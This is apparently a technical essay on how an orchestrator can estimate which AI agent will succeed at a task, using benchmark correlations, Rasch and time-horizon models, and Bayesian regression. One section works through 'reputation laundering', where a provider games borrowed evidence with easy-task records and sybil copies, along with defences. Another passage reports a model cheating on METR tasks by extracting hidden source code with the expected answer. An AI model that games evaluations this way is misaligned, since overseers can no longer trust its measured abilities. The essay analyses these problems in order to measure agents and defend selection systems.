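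Correlations depend on which models are in the sample. Newer models tend to be better than older ones at almost everything, so a sample that spans several years will show strong correlations. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The size of this drop is very uncertain (95% interval −5.3 to 32.7 points). Still, an orchestrator choosing between agents released in the same month should probably expect weaker correlations than a leaderboard suggests.

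*APTBench* (2025) found almost no positive relationship between general benchmarks and agent benchmarks. It compared five tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding with SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench (tasks in a command-line interface) and two branches of a later version of τ-bench. Most of the correlations were weak and negative. This can happen when the models in a sample have similar general ability, because their remaining differences come mostly from specialised skills and chance.

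Zhu also tested whether results on 11 benchmarks could predict the twelfth. For four benchmarks of professional work and tool use, a model's average score on the other benchmarks explained 77 per cent of the variation. Allowing for three separate factors raised this to 81 per cent, but the improvement disappeared with a different family of prediction methods, so it isn't very reliable. So for whole models on broad benchmarks, a general average contains most of the useful information, and knowing which skills are most closely related adds a little.

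Two highly correlated skills can have very different success rates. Suppose every agent succeeds 30 percentage points less often on payments than on edits. The two skills are perfectly correlated, but an agent's record on edits greatly overstates how well it will handle payments. Xia and Wang's adaptive method doesn't correct for this difference. It subtracts each skill's average when measuring correlation, but then borrows the raw success rates to make its estimates.

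This can lead to the wrong choice even when every record is accurate. Suppose agent E has succeeded at 18 of 20 edits and 12 of 20 payments, while agent F has succeeded at 17 of 20 edits and never attempted a payment. With a coupling of 0.1, E's estimate for payments is 13.8/22, or 0.63. F's is 0.85, because all its evidence comes from the easier skill. The orchestrator picks F for payments, although F is probably slightly worse at both skills. A simple correction is to borrow only the agent's difference from the average on the related skill. If the averages are 0.90 on edits and 0.60 on payments, F is 0.05 below average on edits, so its estimate for payments becomes 0.55.

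### The AppWorld test

Xia and Wang used published results from AppWorld to test whether real agents specialise enough for skill to matter. AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps and the digital lives of about 100 people, according to Princeton HAL's *AppWorld Challenge* page. Their test covered 14 agents, built from four scaffolds and four language models, on the same 168 tasks. Xia and Wang labelled each task by its main app, which gave seven skills, such as using the phone, taking notes and making payments with Venmo.

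They then compared three ways of choosing an agent, in what they call the Conditional Information Value Test:

| Choice of agent | Success rate | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best single agent for everything | 0.488 | 0.743 |
| Best agent for each skill | 0.542 | 0.784 |
| Best agent for each task | 0.798 | 0.933 |

The score gives partial credit. The success rates correspond to 82, 91 and 134 of the 168 tasks, so choosing by skill gained nine tasks. The last row is an upper limit that no orchestrator could reach, since it requires knowing beforehand which of 14 agents will succeed at each task. Choosing by skill passes the test if it adds at least 0.03, choosing by task adds at least 0.05, and the best agent isn't the same for every skill. The results met all three conditions.

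This comparison is biased toward choosing by skill. Xia and Wang chose the best agent for each skill and measured its success on the same outcomes, without held-out tasks or confidence intervals. Under this procedure, choosing by skill can never do worse than using one agent throughout, because the orchestrator could always have kept that agent. They present the positive gain on both measures as evidence that the effect is real, but neither gain could have been negative.

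Chance alone could produce a gain of similar size. Suppose four agents each succeed at half the tasks in every skill, with 24 tasks per skill and a correlation of 0.5 between two agents' outcomes on the same task. None of them specialises, but one will usually be luckier than the others on any given skill. Choosing the apparent best agent for each skill would produce an average gain of about 0.046 in success rate, compared with the reported 0.054. If three of the agents were ten percentage points weaker than the fourth, the illusory gain would be about 0.02. The share of the reported gain due to chance depends on how evenly matched the agents were, but it could be substantial.

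The 168 tasks also provide less evidence than 168 independent tasks would. *TabAgent* (2026) notes that AppWorld has 250 scenarios with three tasks each, so the 168 tasks come from 56 scenarios, or about eight scenarios per skill. Tasks from the same scenario are variations on one instruction, so their outcomes are correlated and luck has more influence on which agent scores highest.

Xia and Wang repeated the test on tasks of each difficulty level and on AppWorld's harder split:

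| Tasks | Attempts per cell | Correlation between skills | Gain in score from choosing by skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal split | 24.0 | 0.79 | 0.041 |
| Normal split, difficulty 1 | 11.4 | 0.56 | 0.063 |
| Normal split, difficulty 2 | 12.0 | 0.62 | 0.089 |
| Normal split, difficulty 3 | 9.0 | 0.68 | 0.059 |
| Harder split | 47.5 | 0.82 | 0.010 |

They conclude that choosing agents by skill is worth more when skills are less correlated. Differences in the number of attempts per cell could also explain this pattern. Fewer attempts give luck more influence over which agent appears best, which inflates the gain. They also make the success rates noisier, which lowers the measured correlation. Consistent with this explanation, the three smallest samples have the largest gains and the lowest correlations. The gain almost vanishes on the harder split, which has the most evidence.

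A fairer test would choose the best agent for each skill on some scenarios and measure its success on others. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld* page has public task-by-task results for eight models on 521 tasks, which could be used for such a test. Researchers could also reduce each cell to one or two outcomes and check whether borrowing leads to better choices. Xia and Wang tested the benefit of borrowing only in simulation. Their AppWorld comparison shows how much choosing agents by skill might help with about 24 outcomes per cell, which is enough data that borrowing would hardly be needed.

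The agents in the comparison also used old models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, DeepSeek-Coder and Llama 3 70B, all released by 2024. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 with a code-writing scaffold succeeded at 85.3 per cent of a set of tasks from AppWorld's harder split. The older agents had a lower success rate on the normal split, even with the best of the 14 chosen for every task. Choosing agents by skill can't add much when one agent succeeds at nearly everything.

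Newer agents still differ on harder work. Chen and colleagues modified AppWorld tasks so that the agent had to consult the user because the request was ambiguous or impossible, or because an action needed approval. With the code-writing scaffold, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 61.8 per cent of the impossible requests, 50.0 per cent of the ambiguous ones and 60.8 per cent of those needing approval. Qwen 3.7 Max completed more of those needing approval (67.7 per cent) but fewer of the ambiguous ones (33.3 per cent). Using Qwen for approvals and Claude for the rest would raise the overall success rate on these three kinds of task from 57.5 per cent with Claude alone to 59.8 per cent, a gain of seven tasks in 306. The true gain may be smaller, because this calculation also uses the same outcomes both to choose the agents and to score them.

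### Manipulating borrowed evidence

An agent's provider can exploit borrowing by building up a good record on an easy skill to win tasks on a hard one. Xia and Wang call this reputation laundering. It works because the coupling cancels out when an agent has no direct evidence. If an agent has made B attempts at an easy skill with success rate o, and none at the target skill, its estimate for the target skill is

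w B o / (w B) = o,

whatever the values of B and w, as long as both are above zero. A single successful note-taking task would give the agent an estimate of 1.0 for phone tasks. An honest agent with 23 successes in 24 phone tasks would lose to it.

Xia and Wang simulated this attack on the AppWorld results. They added an agent with a perfect record on notes and no ability to use the phone. The two skills had a correlation of 0.86 among the honest agents, and the pair had passed the test for choosing by skill. With a coupling of 0.1, the orchestrator gave the phone tasks to the new agent, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94. The attack worked at couplings of 0.05 and above. According to the formula, any positive coupling should be enough, so 0.05 may be the lowest value they tried.

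The false record also distorted the value test. Among the honest agents, choosing by skill was worth 0.19 on this pair. When the test included the attacker, the attacker's perfect record on notes made it look like the best single agent, and the apparent value of choosing by skill fell to −0.06. An orchestrator that relied on this result would have gone back to a single score, which the same attacker could also exploit.

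Several defences failed. Adaptive coupling didn't help, because the skills really were correlated among honest agents. Capping the amount of borrowed evidence didn't help either, because one borrowed outcome is enough. A detector identified every agent with a perfect record on the easy skill and no record on the target skill, but this has no effect unless the orchestrator also stops using those agents.

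The defence that worked was to allow borrowing only for agents that have made at least one attempt at the target skill. This rule reduced the regret from the attack to zero. Attackers can get around it by making an attempt and failing. If an agent has f failures on the target skill and B successes on the easy one, its estimate is wB/(wB + f). To beat a rival with an estimate of r, it needs

B > f r / (w(1 − r)).

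With a coupling of 0.1 and a rival at 0.8, an attacker needs more than 40 easy successes for each failure. In Xia and Wang's test, an attacker with one failure needed 64 easy successes to win the phone tasks again, and one with two or more failures didn't win them with up to 64. But the number needed grows only in proportion to the number of failures, and an attacker could complete hundreds of easy tasks if they require almost no resources.

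A lucky success would be even more useful to the attacker. Suppose an agent succeeds at the hard skill one time in five. Its provider could register several copies under different names and have each attempt one hard task. On average, the fifth copy would be the first to succeed. With a perfect record on the easy skill and one success in one attempt at the hard skill, that copy would have an estimate of 1.0.

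Adding imaginary outcomes, as the Beta estimate does, would also weaken the attack. With one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, a single easy success at a coupling of 0.1 gives an estimate of 1.1/2.1, or 0.52, instead of 1.0. The attacker would then need more than 80 easy successes to exceed 0.9. Imaginary outcomes also make a cap on borrowing useful. If borrowed evidence counts for at most four outcomes, the estimate for an agent with no direct evidence can't exceed 5/6, or 0.83. Xia and Wang's finding that caps are useless therefore applies to their estimator, which has no imaginary outcomes, and may not hold for others.

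Requiring direct evidence also disadvantages honest agents, because it prevents borrowing in empty cells, where the orchestrator needs it most. An agent that has succeeded at 180 of 200 payments but has never handled a refund gets no credit for the payments when it applies for its first refund task. The formula gives no estimate (0 divided by 0), so the orchestrator must use a default, as it does for any empty cell.

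Xia and Wang didn't measure this drawback. All 14 honest agents had attempted the same tasks, so each already had direct evidence on every skill and the rule never affected them. In an open marketplace, many honest agents would be newcomers to most skills. An orchestrator could give each newcomer a low-stakes task or a test, but one result can change an agent's estimate a lot. If agent D, with 18 successes in 20 payments, had attempted only one refund, its estimate for refunds would be 0.93 after a success and 0.60 after a failure, so a threshold of 0.8 would exclude it after a single unlucky attempt.

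Requiring three successes in a row before allowing any borrowing would let far fewer attackers through by luck, since an agent that succeeds one time in five has only a 1 in 125 chance of passing. But an honest agent that succeeds four times in five would pass only about half the time, and the orchestrator would have to provide and check up to three tasks for every newcomer in every skill.

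## Separating the agent's ability from the task's difficulty

Agent F looked like the better choice for payments only because its record came from easier work. Subtracting each skill's average success rate helps correct for this, but tasks that use the same skill also differ in difficulty. Percentage points are also an awkward unit for the correction, because an agent that succeeds 95 per cent of the time can't gain ten points. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, offers a better unit. It gives each agent a number for ability and each task a number for difficulty, and estimates both from the same outcomes.

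### The Rasch model

In the simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, an agent with ability α succeeds at a task with difficulty β with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(β − α)).

The chance of success is 50 per cent when ability equals difficulty. The odds of success, P/(1 − P), equal e^(α − β), so one extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.72 on every task. Suppose agent G has an ability of 2 and agent H an ability of 1:

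| Task | G | H | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy (difficulty −1) | 95% | 88% | 7 points |
| Hard (difficulty 2) | 50% | 27% | 23 points |
| Very hard (difficulty 5) | 5% | 2% | 3 points |

The difference between G's and H's success rates changes from task to task, although their abilities stay one unit apart. On a benchmark of easy tasks, G and H would look almost equally good.

The same reasoning changes the forecast for F. Its 17 successes in 20 edits put it 0.46 log-odds units below an average agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of edits. If the average agent succeeds at 60 per cent of payments, F's predicted success rate on payments is 0.49, compared with the 0.55 we got by subtracting percentage points.

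To fit the model, a program searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed outcomes most probable. Only the differences between them affect the predictions, so it fixes the average ability at zero. The model can separate ability from difficulty because some comparisons between agents don't depend on difficulty at all. If G and H each attempt a task once and exactly one of them succeeds, the probability that it was G is

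1 / (1 + e^(αH − αG)) = 0.73,

whatever the task's difficulty, because β cancels out.

An agent's ability can be separated from the difficulty of its tasks only if agents have tasks in common. Two agents that have never attempted the same task can still be compared through a third that shares tasks with both. But if an orchestrator gives each job once, to a single agent, no agents share tasks, and it can't tell from the outcomes whether an agent succeeded because it was capable or because its jobs were easy. The orchestrator would have to give some jobs to several agents, or test each agent on tasks whose difficulty is already known.

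Test tasks are most informative about the agent's ability when it succeeds at them about half the time. After 20 such tasks, the standard error of the ability estimate is about 0.45. After 20 tasks at which the agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time, it is about 1.03, because nearly every outcome was predictable.

### Eleven agents on one scale

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) fitted the Rasch model to results from eleven agents that had each attempted 250 security tasks four times. In each task, the agent had to find and repair flaws that the researchers had added to real open-source software, without being told what or where the flaws were. The agents fell into three tiers, with predicted success rates of 77, 61 and 42 per cent on the task of median difficulty.

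These three figures are enough to calculate the tiers' predicted success on other tasks:

| Difficulty | Top four agents | Middle two | Lower five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 units below the median | 96% | 92% | 84% |
| Median | 77% | 61% | 42% |
| 2 units above the median | 31% | 17% | 9% |

Every agent attempted every task equally often, so the fit ranks the agents in the same order as their plain success rates. Unlike the success rates, it also places the tasks on the same scale as the agents. According to the fit, 66 of the tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) were so difficult that even the strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5, would fail them more often than not. Its overall success rate of 67 per cent doesn't show how many such tasks there were.

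Some of the results don't fit the Rasch model well. Under this model, the agent with higher ability has a better chance at every task, so it should also solve more tasks when each agent gets four tries. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 64.2 per cent of its attempts and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 57.6 per cent, but with four tries DeepSeek solved 184 tasks and Astra solved 182.

Astra also never solved 33 tasks that Opus 5.5 solved at least once, and Opus never solved 17 tasks that Astra solved at least once. If the two agents were equally able and the task difficulties followed a bell curve consistent with the fit, luck would produce roughly a dozen such tasks for each agent. The larger numbers suggest that the two agents find different tasks hard. Refusals may be part of the reason, because attempts blocked by a provider's safety filter counted as failures.

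### Why a good fit says little about new tasks

In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) fitted the Rasch model to a much larger dataset, with 497 agents and 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, and report an AUC of 0.937. The AUC is the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

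The figure comes from the same agent–task pairs that Krsteski and Meyer used to fit the model, so each task's difficulty estimate was based partly on the outcomes that the model then ranked. A fairer test would hide some pairs during fitting and predict their outcomes afterwards. Even that test would apply only to tasks that other agents had attempted, because the model has no difficulty estimate for a task that nobody has tried.

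Krsteski and Meyer show how much of the AUC comes from knowing which agents are good. When they gave every task the same difficulty, the AUC was 0.715, which kept about half of the fitted model's improvement over guessing. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUC to 0.806, although these averages can't distinguish easy tasks from hard ones within a benchmark.

AUC also does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed success rates. Halving all of a predictor's probabilities would not change its AUC, but an orchestrator that delegates only when the predicted probability is at least 0.8 would stop delegating altogether.

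Without an estimate of a new task's difficulty, the orchestrator can average the agent's chance of success over the difficulties of similar tasks. Suppose an agent's ability is 2 units above the average difficulty of payments. Its chance of success on a payment of average difficulty is 0.88. But if the difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, its average chance over all payments is only 0.78, because its chance falls more on hard payments than it rises on easy ones. If the orchestrator's threshold for delegating is between 0.78 and 0.88, it would delegate if it used the average difficulty but not if it averaged the probabilities. The alternative is to predict each task's difficulty from its description.

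Fitted difficulty also includes anything else that made agents fail. In Krsteski and Meyer's data, agents succeeded 9 per cent of the time on one software task, which gave it a difficulty of 2.58. OpenAI had audited the task and found that its instructions left out information the agent needed. Likewise, fitted ability includes the effect of the scaffold and tools, so it describes the agent as a whole.

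### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR mostly pays professionals to do the tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, and fits a curve for each agent that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of human time.

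If h is the human time and H the agent's 50% horizon, the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (h/H)ˢ).

The log-odds of success equal s(ln H − ln h), where H is the agent's horizon and h is the time a human takes to do the task. This is the Rasch model with ln H as ability and ln h as difficulty, except that each agent has its own slope, s, which determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

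Two horizons are enough to recover the curve. On the suite METR used in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, so

s = ln 4 / ln(289/27) = 0.58.

For comparison, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 137 and 25 minutes, which imply a slope of 0.81.

| Human time | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 91% | 94% |
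| 27 minutes | 80% | 79% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 66% |
| 10 hours | 39% | 23% |

Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was more than twice as long as GPT-5's, but an orchestrator with a success threshold of 0.8 would treat them almost the same, delegating tasks of up to 27 minutes to Opus 4.5 and up to 25 minutes to GPT-5. Their success curves cross at about 20 minutes, and GPT-5 is slightly ahead on shorter tasks, though that lead could easily be noise. The Rasch model can't represent curves that cross, because it gives every agent the same slope.

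Requiring a higher success rate shortens the time horizon. Opus 4.5's curve implies 95 per cent success on tasks of just under two minutes, and 99 per cent on tasks of seven seconds. The curve is not reliable that far out. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

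### Later measurements and the limits of the suite

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger suite of tasks, and the new values mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose to 320 minutes. In March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method, and in May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". If an agent succeeds at nearly all the tasks, its 50% horizon depends on very few outcomes or lies beyond the longest task.

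Cheating can make a horizon hard to interpret even within that range. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that were more open-ended and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. Models did worse at tasks that required judgement than at coding. METR's staff didn't consider any of the model-designed evaluations useful.

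### How closely human time tracks difficulty

Before any agent has attempted a task, an orchestrator can estimate how long a person would need for it, so human time offers a way to estimate the difficulty of new tasks. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely human time matches the difficulty implied by agents' outcomes. It used a two-parameter model, which multiplies α − β by a separate slope for each task. A task with a steep slope sharply separates strong agents from weak ones, while success on a task with a slope of zero doesn't depend on ability.

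On METR's 170 tasks, fitted difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, with an R² of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect fit. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. The wide range of human times, from a second to many hours, makes a high R² easier to achieve. On Cybench, a set of security challenges, R² was 0.45, although 92.3 per cent of the times predicted from agents' outcomes were between half and twice the actual time. Liu and colleagues excluded the challenges that no model solved, because their difficulty couldn't be estimated reliably.

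They also tested how much data the fit needs. They had outcomes for 51 per cent of the possible model–task pairs. After they deleted 70 per cent of those at random, the re-estimated difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the originals, and the abilities had one of 0.98. This is encouraging for records with gaps, but random deletion leaves plenty of tasks that several agents have attempted. An orchestrator that always sends the same kind of task to the same agent has far fewer such tasks in its records.

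Tasks that take people equally long can still differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. METR reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5's curve predicts a success rate between 44 and 58 per cent for tasks of that length. If every task had a success rate of 50 per cent, six runs would all succeed on fewer than 2 per cent of the tasks. The curve gives a reasonable average, but the orchestrator could predict success much more accurately if it knew which third a task belonged to.

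The human times are uncertain as well. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more robust than the estimated horizon lengths.

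An orchestrator that compares agents only with each other can ignore an error that affects all tasks equally. But it will probably judge the difficulty of new jobs by how long its own staff take, and they know the work better than METR's contractors did. Suppose a job takes an employee 27 minutes but would take a skilled newcomer an hour. Using the employee's time would put Opus 4.5's predicted success rate at 80 per cent, when it should be 71 per cent.

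### When one ability isn't enough

The Rasch model and the two-parameter model both assume that, on every task, a more able agent is at least as likely to succeed as a less able one. The Rasch model also assumes that the same tasks are hardest for all agents. An agent that is strong at one skill and weak at another breaks these assumptions.

Agents A and B are an example. If both have long records with equal numbers of edits and payments, fitting the Rasch model gives:

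| | True rate | Fitted rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, edits | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| B, edits | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| A, payments | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| B, payments | 0.70 | 0.58 |

The model ranks B above A on both skills because B has the higher overall success rate. An orchestrator that relied on this ranking would give the edits to B, even though A succeeds at 95 per cent of them and B's true success rate on them is below the threshold of 0.8.

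The time horizon has the same limitation. METR measures it mostly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) notes that AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports similar unevenness in the company's own research. In October, its agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. By kind of work, they succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Differences in task length may explain some of that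 54-point range, but the two length groups differed by only 11 points.

### Several abilities per agent

The usual remedy is to give each agent several abilities and to specify how much each task depends on them. With K abilities, the log-odds of success become

λ₁α₁ + λ₂α₂ + … + λ_Kα_K − β,

where the weights λ belong to the task and the abilities α to the agent. If edits depend only on the first ability and payments only on the second, the model can match A's and B's true success rates exactly.

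The formula adds the abilities together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. This is wrong for a job that requires an edit followed by a payment, since A's skill at editing doesn't help it make the payment.

Modeling more than one ability per agent requires more data. The Rasch model for CWE-bench has 260 free parameters, one for each agent and each task, minus one for fixing the scale. A model with two abilities per agent and unrestricted weights would have 766. The program would have to estimate two weights and a difficulty for each task from the results of only eleven agents. Repeating the attempts wouldn't help much, because it adds no new agents.

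Labelling the tasks by skill in advance removes most of the extra task parameters, but each agent still needs enough outcomes to estimate every ability. With 20 outcomes on tasks at which an agent succeeds about half the time, the estimated range for its chance of success on another such task is 0.29 to 0.71. If the 20 outcomes are split evenly between four unrelated abilities, the range for each is 0.15 to 0.85. If the abilities are correlated, using outcomes for one ability to help estimate the others can narrow these ranges.

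The number of abilities an orchestrator needs to estimate for each agent depends on what it wants to predict. In Zhu's leaderboard analysis, three factors predicted a model's score on an unseen benchmark barely better than one did. But benchmark scores average over hundreds of tasks, which hides much of the disagreement between agents. The 33 tasks that only Opus solved and the 17 that only Astra solved suggest that agents disagree more on single tasks.

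A second ability would help only if these disagreements followed a pattern, for instance if Astra were consistently better at cryptography tasks. If each agent has its own scattered set of tasks that it can't do, adding a second ability would make the model fit the existing record more closely but wouldn't predict the next task any better. Krsteski and Meyer report a high AUC, but they fitted only one ability per agent, so their result doesn't show whether a second would improve predictions.

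Adding abilities to the model nearly always improves its fit to the data used to fit it. To decide how many to keep, an orchestrator can set aside a random tenth of the agent–task pairs, including all attempts at each pair, and fit the model to the rest with one, two and three abilities. It can then compare how well each version's probabilities match the outcomes it set aside. If it sets aside single attempts instead, other attempts by the same agent at the same task will remain in the fitting data, and the version with more abilities could score better by memorising them.

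## Predicting success on a new task from its features

Nobody has a fitted difficulty for a task that no agent has attempted, but the orchestrator can read the task before delegating it. A regression model predicts success from features the orchestrator can observe, such as the kind of task, the language of the instructions, the tools and the agent. For success-or-failure outcomes, the usual choice is logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the weighted features to get the log-odds of success:

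ln(P / (1 − P)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_dx_d.

Many features are 1 or 0, for example 1 if the task is a payment and 0 otherwise. The Rasch model is the special case in which the only features are the identities of the agent and the task.

In the Bayesian version, the orchestrator starts with a prior distribution for the weights. A normal distribution centred on zero, for example, expresses the belief that most features matter little. Bayes' rule then updates the prior from the recorded outcomes. There is no neat formula like the one for the Beta distribution, so software approximates the posterior, often with another normal distribution. To predict success on a new task with features x, the orchestrator averages over all the weights that are still plausible:

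P(success | x) = ∫ σ(w·x) p(w | record) dw,

where w·x is the weighted sum and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts log-odds into a probability.

Agent A's payment with German instructions, which belonged to two reference classes at once, makes a good example. A's record contains:

| Tasks | Successes | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edits, other instructions | 353 of 370 | 3.03 |
| Edits, German instructions | 27 of 30 | 2.20 |
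| Payments, other instructions | 40 of 100 | −0.41 |
| Payments, German instructions | none attempted | |

German instructions lowered the log-odds of success by 0.84 on edits. If they have the same effect on payments, the log-odds for the new task are −1.24, a 22 per cent chance of success. This is below the success rates for payments, for German tasks and for the whole record. The German tasks had a high success rate only because they were all edits.

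With only three failures among the German edits, the 95% range for this prediction is wide, from 0.07 to 0.53. The prediction also depends on the orchestrator's prior. Under a prior in which the language of the instructions usually changes the log-odds by about 0.5 or less, the estimated effect shrinks to −0.31 and the predicted chance of success rises to about a third.

The prediction assumes that German instructions have the same effect on payments as on edits. The orchestrator can relax this assumption by adding a feature that equals 1 only for German payments. A has no outcomes on German payments, so the prior alone determines the new feature's weight. If that prior has a standard deviation of 1, the prediction hardly changes, but its range widens from 0.17–0.54 to 0.05–0.81, which better reflects what the orchestrator knows.

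### Averaging over the uncertainty

Suppose the model estimates the log-odds of success at 1.0, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Ignoring the uncertainty gives σ(1.0), or 0.73. Averaging over it gives about 0.67. The average is lower, as it was for payments of varying difficulty, because the curve that converts log-odds to probability flattens towards the top. For a log-odds estimate μ with standard deviation s, a good approximation is

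P ≈ σ( μ / √(1 + πs²/8) ).

An orchestrator with a threshold of 0.7 would delegate the task if it ignored the uncertainty, but not if it averaged over it. The averaged figure, which is lower, is the right one for this decision because a failure does the same harm whether it results from chance or from something the orchestrator didn't know.

The correction matters most when failures have serious consequences. At log-odds of 3.0 and the same standard deviation, it lowers the predicted success rate from 0.95 to 0.90, which doubles the expected number of failures. With more relevant outcomes, s shrinks and the two figures converge.

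### Similar tasks and Gaussian processes

An orchestrator may find it easier to judge how similar two tasks are than to list every feature that matters. A Gaussian process can use these similarity judgments. It treats the agent's underlying score f(x) on each possible task x as unknown, and a function k(x, x′) specifies how strongly the scores on any two tasks covary. An outcome on one task therefore also changes the estimates for similar tasks.

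Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, used this approach to model people's trust in robots. Their similarity function is

k(x, x′) = exp( −(x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′) ),

which equals 1 for identical tasks and approaches 0 as their descriptions diverge. The matrix M, which the model learns from data, determines which differences count. If the prior mean is zero, the predicted chance of success is

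P = Φ( μ(x) / √(σₙ² + v(x)) ),

where μ(x) and v(x) are the current mean and variance of f(x), σₙ² is the noise in individual outcomes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like σ. Because the variance is part of the formula, the prediction already averages over the uncertainty.

Suppose both variances start at 1, so that every task has a predicted success rate of 0.50, and the agent then succeeds once:

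| Similarity of the new task to the old one | New prediction |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (the same task) | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 0.50 |

The first figure matches the Beta estimate after one success from a uniform prior. The model also limits how much the orchestrator can infer about one task from the agent's record on another. If the agent succeeds 98 per cent of the time over a very long record on the old task, the prediction for a task with a similarity of 0.5 is only 0.78. Under Xia and Wang's fixed coupling, a long enough record on one skill would outweigh any evidence about another.

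In two experiments with 32 people, Soh and colleagues tested how trust in a robot transfers between tasks. In one, a real robot picked up household objects and moved around a room. In the other, a simulated self-driving car parked and handled junctions. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they trusted the robot or car to do three tasks, watched it succeed or fail at two others, and then rated the three tasks again.

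After the household demonstrations, participants' trust in another task differed from their trust in the observed one by an average of 0.28 points if the tasks were in the same category and 1.78 points if they weren't. Trust in tasks from the other category still changed somewhat. Successes also transferred more readily to easier tasks than to harder ones. In the driving experiment, trust in an easier task differed from trust in the observed one by 1.25 points, compared with 2.43 for a harder task. Failures seemed to transfer more readily to harder tasks, but that result wasn't statistically significant.

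A symmetric similarity function can't produce this asymmetry, because the similarity between an easy task and a hard one is the same in both directions. Soh and colleagues therefore start their model with lower estimates for harder tasks, so that it takes more evidence to reach a favourable prediction. An orchestrator could set its starting estimates for agents in the same way.

Participants also filled in a general questionnaire about their trust in the robot. Their answers, which work much like a single score, correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with their trust in the robot on tasks of the same category and difficulty as the ones they had watched, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with their trust in it on tasks of the other category.

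The Gaussian process, which compared tasks by their English descriptions, and a neural network both predicted trust in unseen tasks better than earlier models that kept one trust value per robot. But the two new models predicted what people believed, and the researchers had programmed every success and failure in advance, so the experiment can't show whether those beliefs were accurate. To estimate reliability, an orchestrator would have to fit the same kind of model to task outcomes instead of people's ratings.

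### Predicting the difficulty of coding tasks

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) fitted a regression to real outcomes from four coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, the harder SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0, and GSO, in which the agent must make a program nearly as fast as an expert's version. They first used the Rasch model to estimate the difficulty of each attempted task, then trained a second model to predict those difficulties from the tasks' features.

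The features came from two sources. For the first, Claude Opus 4.6 rated each task on a fixed rubric, for instance from 1 to 5 for how much specialist knowledge it requires, or from 1 (vague symptoms) to 5 (an exact error message) for how precisely it describes the bug. GPT-5.4 explored the program's files and rated their size and complexity, and how much of the program the fix would have to change. The standard set has 15 ratings. The second source was an open model's embedding of the task and its reference solution, which is a long list of numbers that represents the text inside the model.

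To turn features into a difficulty, they used ridge regression, which chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σⱼ (βⱼ − w·fⱼ − b)² + λ‖w‖²,

where βⱼ is the fitted difficulty of task j and fⱼ its features. The last term penalises large weights, so that the model doesn't fit accidental patterns. With normally distributed errors, this gives the same weights as the centre of the Bayesian posterior under a normal prior. Ridge regression therefore amounts to Bayesian regression that keeps the best estimate and discards the uncertainty.

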